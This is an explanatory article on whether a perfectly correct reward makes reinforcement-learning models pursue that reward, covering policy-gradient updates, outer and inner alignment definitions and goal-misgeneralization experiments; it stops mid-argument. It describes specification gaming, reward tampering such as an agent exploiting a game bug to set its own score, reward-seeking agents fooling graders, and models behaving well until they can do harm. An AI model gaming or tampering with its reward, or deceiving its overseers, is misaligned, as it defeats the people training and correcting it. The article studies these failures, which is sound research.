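# Whether a perfectly correct reward signal makes trained models pursue that reward

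## What does a reward do when a model is trained?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning model by trial and error. The model acts, a procedure scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method has long been used in games and robot control. More recently, it has become a standard way to turn language models, which otherwise just continue a text, into assistants that answer questions and write software.

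The scores are often wrong, because a person rating an answer can miss an error and a test suite can pass a program that does not work. Much AI safety research therefore aims to make scoring more accurate, but that leaves open what would happen if the scores were always right. One view is that a perfectly correct reward would specify the right goal, and the remaining task would be to get the model to adopt it. Another is that reward is a tool for shaping the model, and that even with perfect scoring, the model may not end up pursuing the reward or anything it describes. Deciding between these views requires knowing how training uses the score.

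### Policies, episodes and graders

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the current room temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy turns the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes, each a run of situations and actions from start to end, it settles on a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

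In a language model, the network is the policy. The situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), as in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), though many implementations treat the whole reply as a single action. An episode is usually one prompt and one complete reply, but it is longer for a coding agent that runs commands and reads the results.

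Unlike the thermostat, a language model does not start reinforcement learning from nothing. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, where its only task is to predict the next token. The pretrained model has learned a lot, but it has not been trained to answer questions. In Lambert's example, it might continue "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and finally use reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely followed, the instruction training used roughly 10,000 examples and the reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts.

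So the network has already learned a great deal before it receives its first reward, and some of that may be about training itself. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that models trained on internet text can describe deep learning at length. They also asked an early version of GPT-4 a set of questions about model architecture and training. It answered 85 per cent correctly, though it had already finished its reinforcement learning.

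The grader is whatever computes the reward. It can be a very simple program, such as the one in the graph-search task of *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, which compares the model's boxed answer with the true path. *ARCA* (2026), a paper on credit assignment, considers several cases, including one where the reward for code is the share of unit tests it passes. Nobody can write such a program for helpfulness or tact, so developers collect human comparisons between pairs of replies and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then computes the reward.

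The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to every reply the model could give to every prompt. The reward signal is the much smaller set of numbers that the grader delivers during training. Even a long run samples only a tiny share of the possible replies. The reward function also assigns values to the rest, perhaps correct ones, but those values are never used in training.

### The update

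The training algorithm works on the parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. Its objective is the expected reward, which is the average score over the training prompts and over the replies that the current policy would give to them. The simplest algorithm for raising that average is the policy gradient, which Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. After each sampled action it computes:

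new parameters = old parameters + step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

In symbols, with θ for the parameters, α for the step size, R for the reward and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry shows whether increasing that parameter raises or lowers the probability of the action just taken, and how strongly. The reward is a single number that multiplies the whole list, so a reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

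Lambert gives the full derivation of why this raises the expected reward. The parameters affect the expected reward only by making some episodes more probable and others less. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so multiplying each sampled episode's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, then averaging, estimates the direction in which expected reward increases fastest. The terms for how the environment responds to each action drop out because the parameters do not influence them. The algorithm therefore needs one score for each sampled episode, but no formula for the reward function and no information about what the function is meant to express.

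In a simple example, a model faces one situation with two actions, A and B, and has one parameter, called a logit, for each. An action's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each logit. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50, and the step size is 1. Suppose the model samples A and receives a reward of 1. The gradient of A's log-probability is +0.5 for A's logit (1 minus A's probability) and −0.5 for B's logit (minus B's probability). The update changes the logits to +0.5 and −0.5, which raises A's probability from 0.50 to about 0.73. If the model samples A again and receives the same reward, the step is smaller and A's probability rises to about 0.82. If the model had instead sampled B first and received a reward of 0, the update would have multiplied the gradient by 0 and left both probabilities at 0.50.

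Practical systems usually subtract a baseline from the reward, often the average score of the model's other attempts at the same prompt. With a baseline of 0.5 in the toy case, an A that earns 1 counts as +0.5 and a B that earns 0 counts as −0.5. Either result moves the logits to +0.25 and −0.25 and the probability of A to about 0.62. Without the baseline, half of the draws moved the logits by 0.5 and the other half did nothing. The average change is the same in both cases, but with the baseline the update no longer depends on which action the model samples. Outside toy cases, a baseline rarely removes this dependence completely. Subtracting a baseline also means that a reward of zero can make an action less likely. When every attempt at a prompt earns the same score, whether all right or all wrong, the differences are zero and the reward from that prompt changes nothing.

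Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used refinement. It makes several passes over each batch of sampled episodes, whereas the basic method makes one. To keep the repeated passes from changing the policy too much, PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so that pushing the ratio more than, say, 20 per cent from its starting value brings no further gain.

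Many developers also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the algorithm maximises reward minus that penalty. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common in training reasoning models.

Credit assignment is the step that determines which parameters to change, and how, after a reward. The basic method does this without identifying what caused the success. When a long reply receives one score at the end, the simpler algorithms apply that score, minus the baseline, equally to every token, as *ARCA* describes. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, training strengthens the detour along with the rest. A detour that makes no difference should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so its effects should roughly cancel out, but this takes many samples. PPO usually trains an additional network to estimate, token by token, how well the reply is going,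 so different tokens receive different credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls credit assignment an active area of research for reasoning models because it is still hard to know which tokens were responsible for a result.

### Where the reward enters and where it does not

In the standard set-up, the reward is a factor in the update and is not an input to the policy. The model produces its reply, the episode ends, the grader computes a number, and the algorithm uses that number to change the parameters. Ringer (2022) stresses in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* that the model receives nothing at any point in this sequence. Ringer compares training to a breeder keeping the dogs that sit, without ever giving any dog a biscuit, and considers the usual picture of a dog learning to sit for biscuits misleading. The breeding comparison is loose because gradient updates alter one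 network instead of selecting among many, but it correctly treats the reward as part of the process that shapes the model and not as something the model receives.

There are exceptions, though the update doesn't need any of them to work. Decision transformers, a type of model trained on recorded episodes, take a desired total reward as part of their input. A coding agent that can run the test suite gets something very close to its reward before the episode ends. Any language model may also have picked up beliefs about graders from its pretraining text.

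Second, training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. An action with a probability of one in a million has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring in ten thousand episodes, and until it occurs, its reward has no effect, however large. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume conditions that exclude this limit. Training still changes the probability of untried behaviour. In the toy case, the probability of B fell to 0.27 although the model never tried B. In a large network, every prompt uses the same parameters, so an update after one prompt also alters the replies to prompts not used in training, and those replies are never scored.

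The same limit applies to the unwelcome solutions that training sometimes finds. Specification gaming, often called reward hacking, is earning high reward by a solution the designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. The reward could strengthen flipping only after the agent had flipped the block, or come close to it, in some trial. Reward tampering is changing the reward process itself instead of doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from specification gaming and gives a partly hypothetical example. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a particular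 sequence of moves execute arbitrary code, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

After training there may be no reward at all. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training and deployment are separate phases and that the model does not keep learning once it is in use. Its parameters are then fixed, so it acts on what it learned in training, and the grader has no further role. Often a grader could not score the replies anyway, because a user who asks a mathematics question seldom has the correct answer to compare them with. A company that collects user ratings can train a later version on them, but each rating comes after the model has written the reply.

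### Two senses of "the agent maximises reward"

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Lambert describes maximising reward as the agent's goal, and Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning agent as anything that optimises a cumulative reward signal. This usage is common in the field and mostly harmless, but "the agent" can mean either the training algorithm together with the network it is changing, or the trained policy alone.

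The statement that reward is maximised is true of the training algorithm, or nearly so, because its objective is expected reward and each update is an estimate of how to increase it. Applied to the trained policy, the statement is a claim about how the policy selects actions, and the update rule does not determine whether that claim is true. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it will generally be false. Everitt and colleagues ask what agents that do maximise their observed reward would have reason to tamper with. That question is legitimate, but it concerns agents assumed to maximise reward rather than trained policies in general.

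The thermostat's training algorithm maximises the number of time steps that the room spends near 70°F, but the resulting policy is the rule "heat when below 70°F", which doesn't refer to time steps or points. If someone later changed the scoring to reward 60°F without training the thermostat further, it would still heat the room to 70°F. A more elaborate controller could read the current scoring rule from a settings file, work out which temperature earns points, and steer towards it. That controller would let the room cool to 60°F after the change. As long as the scoring rule rewards 70°F, the two can behave identically and earn the same reward, so the training scores alone are not enough to tell which one the algorithm has produced.

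## What is a perfectly correct reward, and what is it said to settle?

Whether a perfect reward would leave only one problem to solve depends on what "perfect" means. It could mean only that every score given during training was correct, or it could mean that the scoring rule would be correct in any situation, which is a much stronger condition. "Pursuing the reward" also has several meanings, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

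For example, developers might train a robot to tidy an office over 10,000 episodes. They want rubbish to end up in the bin, so their grader awards 1 point for each piece the robot puts there and nothing for anything else.

### Five ways for a reward to be correct

In the weakest sense, a reward is perfectly correct if the grader scored every training episode correctly. This describes only the reward signal, and a bad reward function can produce a correct signal. Suppose the grader is a scale under the bin that awards a point for any object. If the robot happened to pick up only rubbish, the scale scored all 10,000 episodes correctly, even though it would also have awarded a point for a phone.

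In a stronger sense, the function is right in all situations like those in training, including ones that never came up. "Like" usually means drawn from the same probability distribution, which here means similar offices with similar litter. The function also has to be right about everything the robot could do in those offices, including things it never did. The scale fails this test if the desks had phones within the robot's reach.

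An even stronger standard requires the function to be right in every possible situation. The robot might move to a hospital, where a paper cup holds a patient's tablets, or to a home, where a crumpled sheet of paper is a child's drawing. The function would have to match the designers' intentions in every situation, but they may not have intentions for all of them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose definitions have shaped this debate, concedes that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world. He thinks the idea of outer alignment starts to break down at that point.

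The score also has to arrive intact. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state s a true reward, Ṙ(s), and an observed reward, R̂(s). A corruption function C, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

When the reward signal is correct, C leaves the true reward unchanged. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum score, so in that state C turns every true reward into 1. The office robot might find that holding a photograph of rubbish up to a camera in the bin scores as well as putting rubbish in it. The same formula covers a badly chosen reward function. Everitt and colleagues apply it to a boat-racing game in which an agent circled in a lagoon,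 hit the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race.

They also prove that an agent can do little about corruption it knows nothing about. They measure regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with one chosen in full knowledge of the environment. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the worst that any policy could have. If a robot distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead, the cake reward could be the false one. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that certain states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. A perfect channel is the special case q = 0, and they warn that assuming this is often not valid. A perfect channel also requires more than correct scores during training. A robot that never thought of the photograph got correct scores throughout, but a more capable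 one may think of it later.

Finally, a reward might depend on the reasons for an action as well as its outcome. One robot might put a used cup in the bin because the cup is rubbish, and another because it puts all white things in the bin. A grader that checks only what is in the bin would reward both equally. To penalise the second robot, a grader would need evidence about what happens inside the robot's network, which test suites and most other graders lack. Some researchers define good feedback as feedback that favours doing the right thing for the right reasons, but most discussions of a perfect reward don't assume anything that strong.

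A reward function that is correct everywhere is also correct in situations like those in training, and it gives correct training scores if the channel works. None of these implications holds in reverse. Sensitivity to reasons is a separate matter, and so is an incorruptible channel, since a perfect function does not prevent a photograph from fooling the camera.

### Can one number per step express the goal?

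Talk of a correct reward function assumes that one exists. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" of 2004 is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Researchers have since worked out when this holds.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied reward functions that depend only on the current step and not on earlier ones. They proved that for some combinations of task and environment, no such function can express the task. One example is a robot on a grid that should keep moving in one direction, no matter which. Their simplest interesting case has two states, and the office robot can illustrate it. Suppose the robot visits two rooms in turn, each with a red bin and a blue bin, and the developers want it to use a different colour in each. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for using the red and blue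 bins in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ those for the second. The two acceptable policies earn r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. The acceptable policies' combined reward equals that of the unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers puts both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. The problem goes away if the robot's current state records which bin it used in the first room.

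Such cases are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. This is a problem for the idea of a reward that is right in every possible situation, at least if the reward may depend only on the current step.

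Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave exact conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they obey five axioms:

- For any two options, the preferences favour one or are indifferent.
- They never go round in a circle.
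- Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change which side is better.
- Between a better and a worse option there is always a gamble that is exactly as good as a given option in the middle.
- Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

The two-room task breaks the last axiom, because using either the red or the blue bin first makes the other one better afterwards. If preferences obey only the first four axioms, a suitable reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the whole history.

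Not everyone accepts that reasonable goals obey the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the hypothesis means excluding goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that an animal may gather food while keeping its risk within a budget, and that goals of this form can break the axiom about mixing. Suppose the office robot should bin as much as it can while breaking, on average, no more than one thing a day. Plan A bins 10 items a day and breaks 1. Plan B bins 14 but breaks 2, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the robot spends a random half of its days on a very cautious plan that bins 4 items and breaks nothing. If it follows A on the other days, it averages 7 items and half a breakage. If it follows B, it averages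 9 items and 1 breakage, which is within the limit, so the mix with B is better. No single number that the robot maximises on average can produce both rankings.

How much this matters depends on what the reward has to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, point out that if the task is a single policy, with a fixed action for each state, there is always a Markov reward that makes that policy optimal. But if the reward has to rank all policies correctly, it can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, which rules out instructions such as "do as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst". It also typically cannot express instructions such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate still prefer this stricter test because training seldom finds the optimal policy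 in a complex environment. The reward must therefore rank the imperfect policies that training does produce.

### Three meanings of "pursuing the reward"

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, liken reward numbers to the syntax of a language, because a reward of 7 means nothing until something connects it to a preference between ways of behaving. Two different reward functions can also express the same preference. "The robot pursues the reward" may therefore mean that the robot pursues the number, that it pursues what the number stands for, or only that the number comes out high.

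In that last sense, it describes results. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what designers or training optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper also defines a system's "behavioural objective" as the objective that perfect inference from its behaviour would recover. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so having a behavioural objective doesn't show that a system has a goal. Likewise, a robot can earn full reward by following a few fixed rules about objects on the floor.

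A robot that pursues what the reward measures has the goal of getting rubbish into the bin. It would carry on if someone unplugged the grader, and it would have no reason to hold up the photograph. A robot that pursues the signal has the number as its goal, and it would hold up the photograph if that scored higher. This second robot is reward-seeking, which means it chooses actions because of what it believes its grader rewards.

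Everitt and colleagues define an idealised agent for each of these two goals. Their "CR agent" maximises expected true reward, and their "RL agent" maximises expected observed reward. With a perfect channel the two rewards are equal in every state, so both agents have the same best behaviour. Their goals still differ, and this affects behaviour as soon as the channel can fail. Although the CR agent aims at the true reward, Everitt and colleagues prove that it can do almost as badly as possible, just like the RL agent, if it cannot learn which states are corrupt. Both agents maximise reward by assumption, not as a result of training.

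Abel and Ho describe psychologists' standard test for telling goals from habits. An experimenter lets a rat learn where the water is in a maze, then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place, it was acting on a goal, and if it keeps going, it was acting on habit. Changing the thermostat's scoring from 70°F to 60°F would be the same kind of test. For the robot, the test would have to break the link between the number and the rubbish, which training with a perfect reward never does.

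### The claim and its definitions

The view that a perfect reward would leave only inner alignment to solve depends on the division between outer and inner alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. Turner objects to this division, as CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) reports, but the view cannot be stated without it.

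Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best would be one. Training is also an optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a "mesa-optimizer" and its objective the "mesa-objective". The programmers' intended goal, the training objective and the mesa-objective may then all differ. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match the intended goal, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective.

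On these definitions the claim looks almost obvious, because a reward that exactly matches the intended goal leaves no outer gap, and only the inner gap can still cause problems. For example, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to go to red things instead, which is now called goal misgeneralization.

In 2020 Hubinger published a fuller set of definitions, because people had begun to use the two terms for models that are not optimisers.

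| Property | What it requires | For the office robot |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment (of a reward function) | Every model that is optimal under the function, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned | Any robot that earned the most points possible would have acceptable aims |
| Inner alignment (of an optimiser) | The best policy for the model's internal objective does nothing bad by the standard of the training objective | The robot plans, and its plans aim at rubbish in the bin |
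| Objective robustness | The best policy for the model's behavioural objective does nothing bad by the standard of the training objective | The robot's behaviour is directed at rubbish in the bin, with or without planning |
| Intent alignment | The best policy for the model's behavioural objective does nothing that people would judge bad or dangerous | What the robot is working towards is acceptable to people |
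| Capability robustness | The model does well on its own behavioural objective in new situations too | The robot can still find and carry rubbish in a hospital |

Hubinger connects the properties by three implications:

inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → good behaviour

If the robot is an optimiser and its internal objective fits the reward, its behaviour is directed at what the reward measures, which gives objective robustness. If the reward also fits what people want, the robot's behaviour is directed at something people want, which gives intent alignment. But the robot may still be clumsy. Even on Hubinger's own account, then, solving outer and inner alignment together does not guarantee good behaviour, which also needs capability robustness.

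### Is a correct reward outer aligned?

Under the 2019 definition it is, provided that "correct" means right in every situation. The reward and the intended goal are then the same, so there is nothing left to prove. Correct scores during training are not enough, because the scale under the bin gave correct scores in training even though it awards points for phones.

The 2020 definition also requires a reward channel that cannot fail. If a robot earns more reward for a photograph than for rubbish, an optimal robot uses the photograph. Hubinger counts the ways of hacking an objective as part of the objective, so he would classify this as an outer alignment failure even if the scoring rule is perfect as written.

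A model that does the best thing in every situation it meets behaves well in all of them, whatever its reasons. One objection was that a model might answer every input correctly while the computation behind the answers broke into the computer running it. Hubinger replied that the definition can count such side effects as part of the model's output.

A more serious objection is that a training run contains finitely many situations, so a model could memorise the best response to each. Such a model would score perfectly in training but could do anything in other situations. If a perfect score on the training data were enough to make a model "optimal", every objective would have an unsafe memoriser among its optimal models, so no objective would be outer aligned.

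Hubinger's answer was that "infinite data" includes deployment, so the model must give the best response to every input it is ever actually given, during training or afterwards. He did not want to require this for every conceivable input, which he thought was stronger than necessary and harder to define. His answer rules out the memoriser, which fails on new inputs, by assuming that the model already handles new situations perfectly. Outer alignment in this sense is a property of the reward function alone, and whether a real training run will generalise well is left to the other conditions.

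Other researchers wanted the training distribution to count, and one proposal makes outer alignment a property of both the objective and the situations used in training. Under that proposal, if a robot misbehaves in hospitals because its developers trained it only in offices, that is an outer alignment failure, so a correct scoring rule does not settle outer alignment. Under Hubinger's definition, by contrast, a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm is never optimal in his limit, because it must eventually fail on some input. He therefore always treats deception as a failure of something other than the reward. His critics replied that such an input might be rare in training and common in deployment, so the model could earn a high training reward and still behave badly.

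On another proposal, outer alignment means that the reward encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment means that the learned policy behaves well in deployment. This makes outer alignment much easier to check, but only inner alignment ultimately matters, and outer alignment is a helpful step towards it. The two definitions have to be adopted together. Suppose the reward function gives 100 points for putting a cat in the bin, but no cat appeared in training. The reward would count as outer aligned, because it encouraged only good behaviour in training. If inner alignment meant doing well by the reward function, a robot that binned cats in deployment would count as both outer and inner aligned.

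*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay on these definitions, sorts failures by their causes. A score that the grader never gave cannot have caused a failure, so the causes must be the rewards given in training and the way the model generalises from them. The essay calls a failure outer if wrong training rewards mainly caused it, and inner if the tendencies of the learning process did. By this definition, correct training scores are enough to rule out outer failures, and the scale under the bin meets that standard. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests settling such disputes by first deciding what the reward function is responsible for and what the training process is responsible for.

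The choice matters in practice because the situations a model meets will not match the ones it trained on. Mathematical guarantees about generalisation usually assume that training and deployment situations come independently from the same distribution. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP that this assumption basically never holds, if only because the date advances. Continuing to train the model during deployment does not remove the difficulty, since the model has to respond to each new situation before anyone can correct it.

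### Does only inner alignment remain?

Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment. If the reward stands for what people want, and the model's behaviour is directed at what the reward stands for, then the behaviour is directed at what people want. This follows by logic alone, so no experiment could refute it. All the uncertainty is about the second condition, which a correct reward does not guarantee.

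Hubinger defines outer alignment in terms of optimal models, but objective robustness requires only that a model's aims involve nothing bad by the standard of the reward. A reward function could therefore have safe optimal policies and still give decent scores to some harmful ones. To close that gap, the reward must also score suboptimal behaviour correctly, which again requires the ranking of all policies that Skalse and Abate found so hard to express.

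Capability robustness also has a problem. One critic imagined an AI researcher with excellent intentions who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Hubinger's definitions count this as a failure of capability, yet it is hard to say what the researcher is bad at. The notion of a behavioural objective also depends on "perfect" inference of an objective from behaviour, and the critic doubted that this idea is clear enough to base the definitions on.

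The claim that only inner alignment remains is false for models that are not optimisers. Suppose the office robot does no planning and has simply learned to carry any loose object on the floor to the bin. This earns full reward in the office, but in a nursery the robot would throw away the toys. The reward was correct, and the robot has no internal objective that could differ from it, so inner alignment in the strict sense does not apply. In Hubinger's scheme this is a failure of objective robustness. Inner alignment is one way to achieve objective robustness, but only for optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising.

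As with the two thermostats, a model's behaviour in training may not show which case it falls under, as Hubinger also said in the AXRP interview. He would not normally call a mere collection of heuristics an optimiser, and he would probably call humans optimisers, though not typical ones. The 2019 paper leaves open whether a system needs internal search to have a coherent goal, and whether internal search is enough to give it one.

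More accurately, even if a reward is right in every situation and delivered through a channel that cannot fail, objective robustness and capability robustness must still be achieved. Some researchers keep the shorter version of the claim by using "inner alignment" for anything that makes a trained model behave well by the standard of its reward. That makes the shorter version true, but critics object that this usage includes every failure of skill. Under this usage, a robot whose only goal is to get rubbish into the bin, but which cannot climb the stairs to do so, would have an inner alignment problem.

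## Can a model trained on a correct reward learn a different goal?

A model trained on a correct reward can learn a different goal. Researchers have shown this repeatedly, mostly in small video games. In new situations, the models stay skilful but pursue a goal other than the one the reward represented. This is called goal misgeneralization, or, in Hubinger's terms, capability robustness without objective robustness.

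### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally defined goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose developers train a policy on a reward function R, then use it in environments that differ from the training environments. The policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little R there because it still acts capably, but as if it were optimising a different reward function, R′.

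"Acts capably" needs a test. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that the policy takes in the new environment. Either τ comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, or it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that turns each observation into a move. Each explanation has a probability, averaged over all its versions:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

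Here η is the prior weight on each reward function R or device d. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

The researchers checked the formula on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths took the shortest route to where the goal used to be. Others wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, then followed it. The formula gave the first kind a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent and the second kind about 7 per cent. Since the paths were written to fit the two categories, this test checks the formula but provides no evidence about trained networks. The calculation also becomes infeasible in large environments, so in the other experiments the only evidence is where the agent went.

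The second kind of path is incompetence. A flawed reward differs from both this and goal misgeneralisation. The agent that flipped the Lego block earned a high reward for the wrong behaviour, whereas an agent that misgeneralises its goal earns a low reward, because the reward function is correct and the agent is not doing what it rewards.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition to any learning system and required that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. If an agent would need long retraining before it could find a coin in an unfamiliar place, it fails because it lacks the capability.

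### The first experiments

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

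The coin seems to have had little influence on the agents. They missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

"Run to the end" could still mean moving right or going to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But PPO's running estimate of how well an episode is going was highest just before the wall, with or without a coin. The policy and the estimate shared most of one network and were trained on the same rewards, but learned different correlates of reward.

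In one maze game, an agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this is a failure depends on which the designers wanted.

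The keys-and-chests task rewarded the agent for each chest it opened, but not for collecting keys. Opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was sensible to collect every key. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory in the corner of the screen.

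Shah and colleagues found a failure that, unlike these, was not designed. It occurred in an agent from another project that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy. This is one of the exceptions in which the policy sees its reward, so the agent had evidence of its losses throughout. Training had never rewarded it for following anyone, but a separate training objective had it predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner more prominent.

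Their language-model example involved no reward. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues about sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for both values and then answers. Gopher also handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and answered only after the user told it the value of 6. Every example in the prompt was correct, but they all also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

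Shah and colleagues were less sure that InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting, had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Its training may have consisted mostly of harmless questions, for which the goals "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice, in which case the reward was incorrect. Outside a game, it can be hard to establish that the rewards were correct.

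### Why correct rewards leave the goal open

Suppose one policy always gets the coin, and another always runs to the end of the level and gets the coin only if it is there. Their average rewards per level depend on how often the coin is somewhere else:

| Training levels with the coin moved | Coin policy | End-of-level policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2% | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
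| 10% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the top row, the two policies earn the same reward however long training lasts. If 2 per cent of 100,000 levels are changed, the coin policy earns 10 and the end-of-level policy earns nothing in 2,000 levels. The average difference across all levels is only 0.2, but the updates from those 2,000 levels strongly favour going to the coin. If the end-of-level policy hit the coin by accident in half of them, the average difference would fall to 0.1.

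Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) generalize the case in the top row in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. They prove that in such an environment, a training method that might return any policy that is optimal in training might return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, such as the grader's approval, even with perfect feedback. The result follows almost directly from the definition, and it shows that this is possible without estimating how likely it is.

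What decides between tied goals, then, is whatever the network finds easier to learn or has already learned. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only how much weight to give each. If policy i has weight w_i and average reward r_i, and the whole mixture averages R̄, the policy gradient raises the logit of policy i at the rate

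w_i · (r_i − R̄)

For two policies that both earn the top reward r*, the gap between their logits therefore grows at the rate (w₁ − w₂) · (r* − R̄). This rate is positive as long as the first policy has more weight than the second and some worse policy still keeps the average reward R̄ below r*. So training widens an initial difference in weight that has nothing to do with reward.

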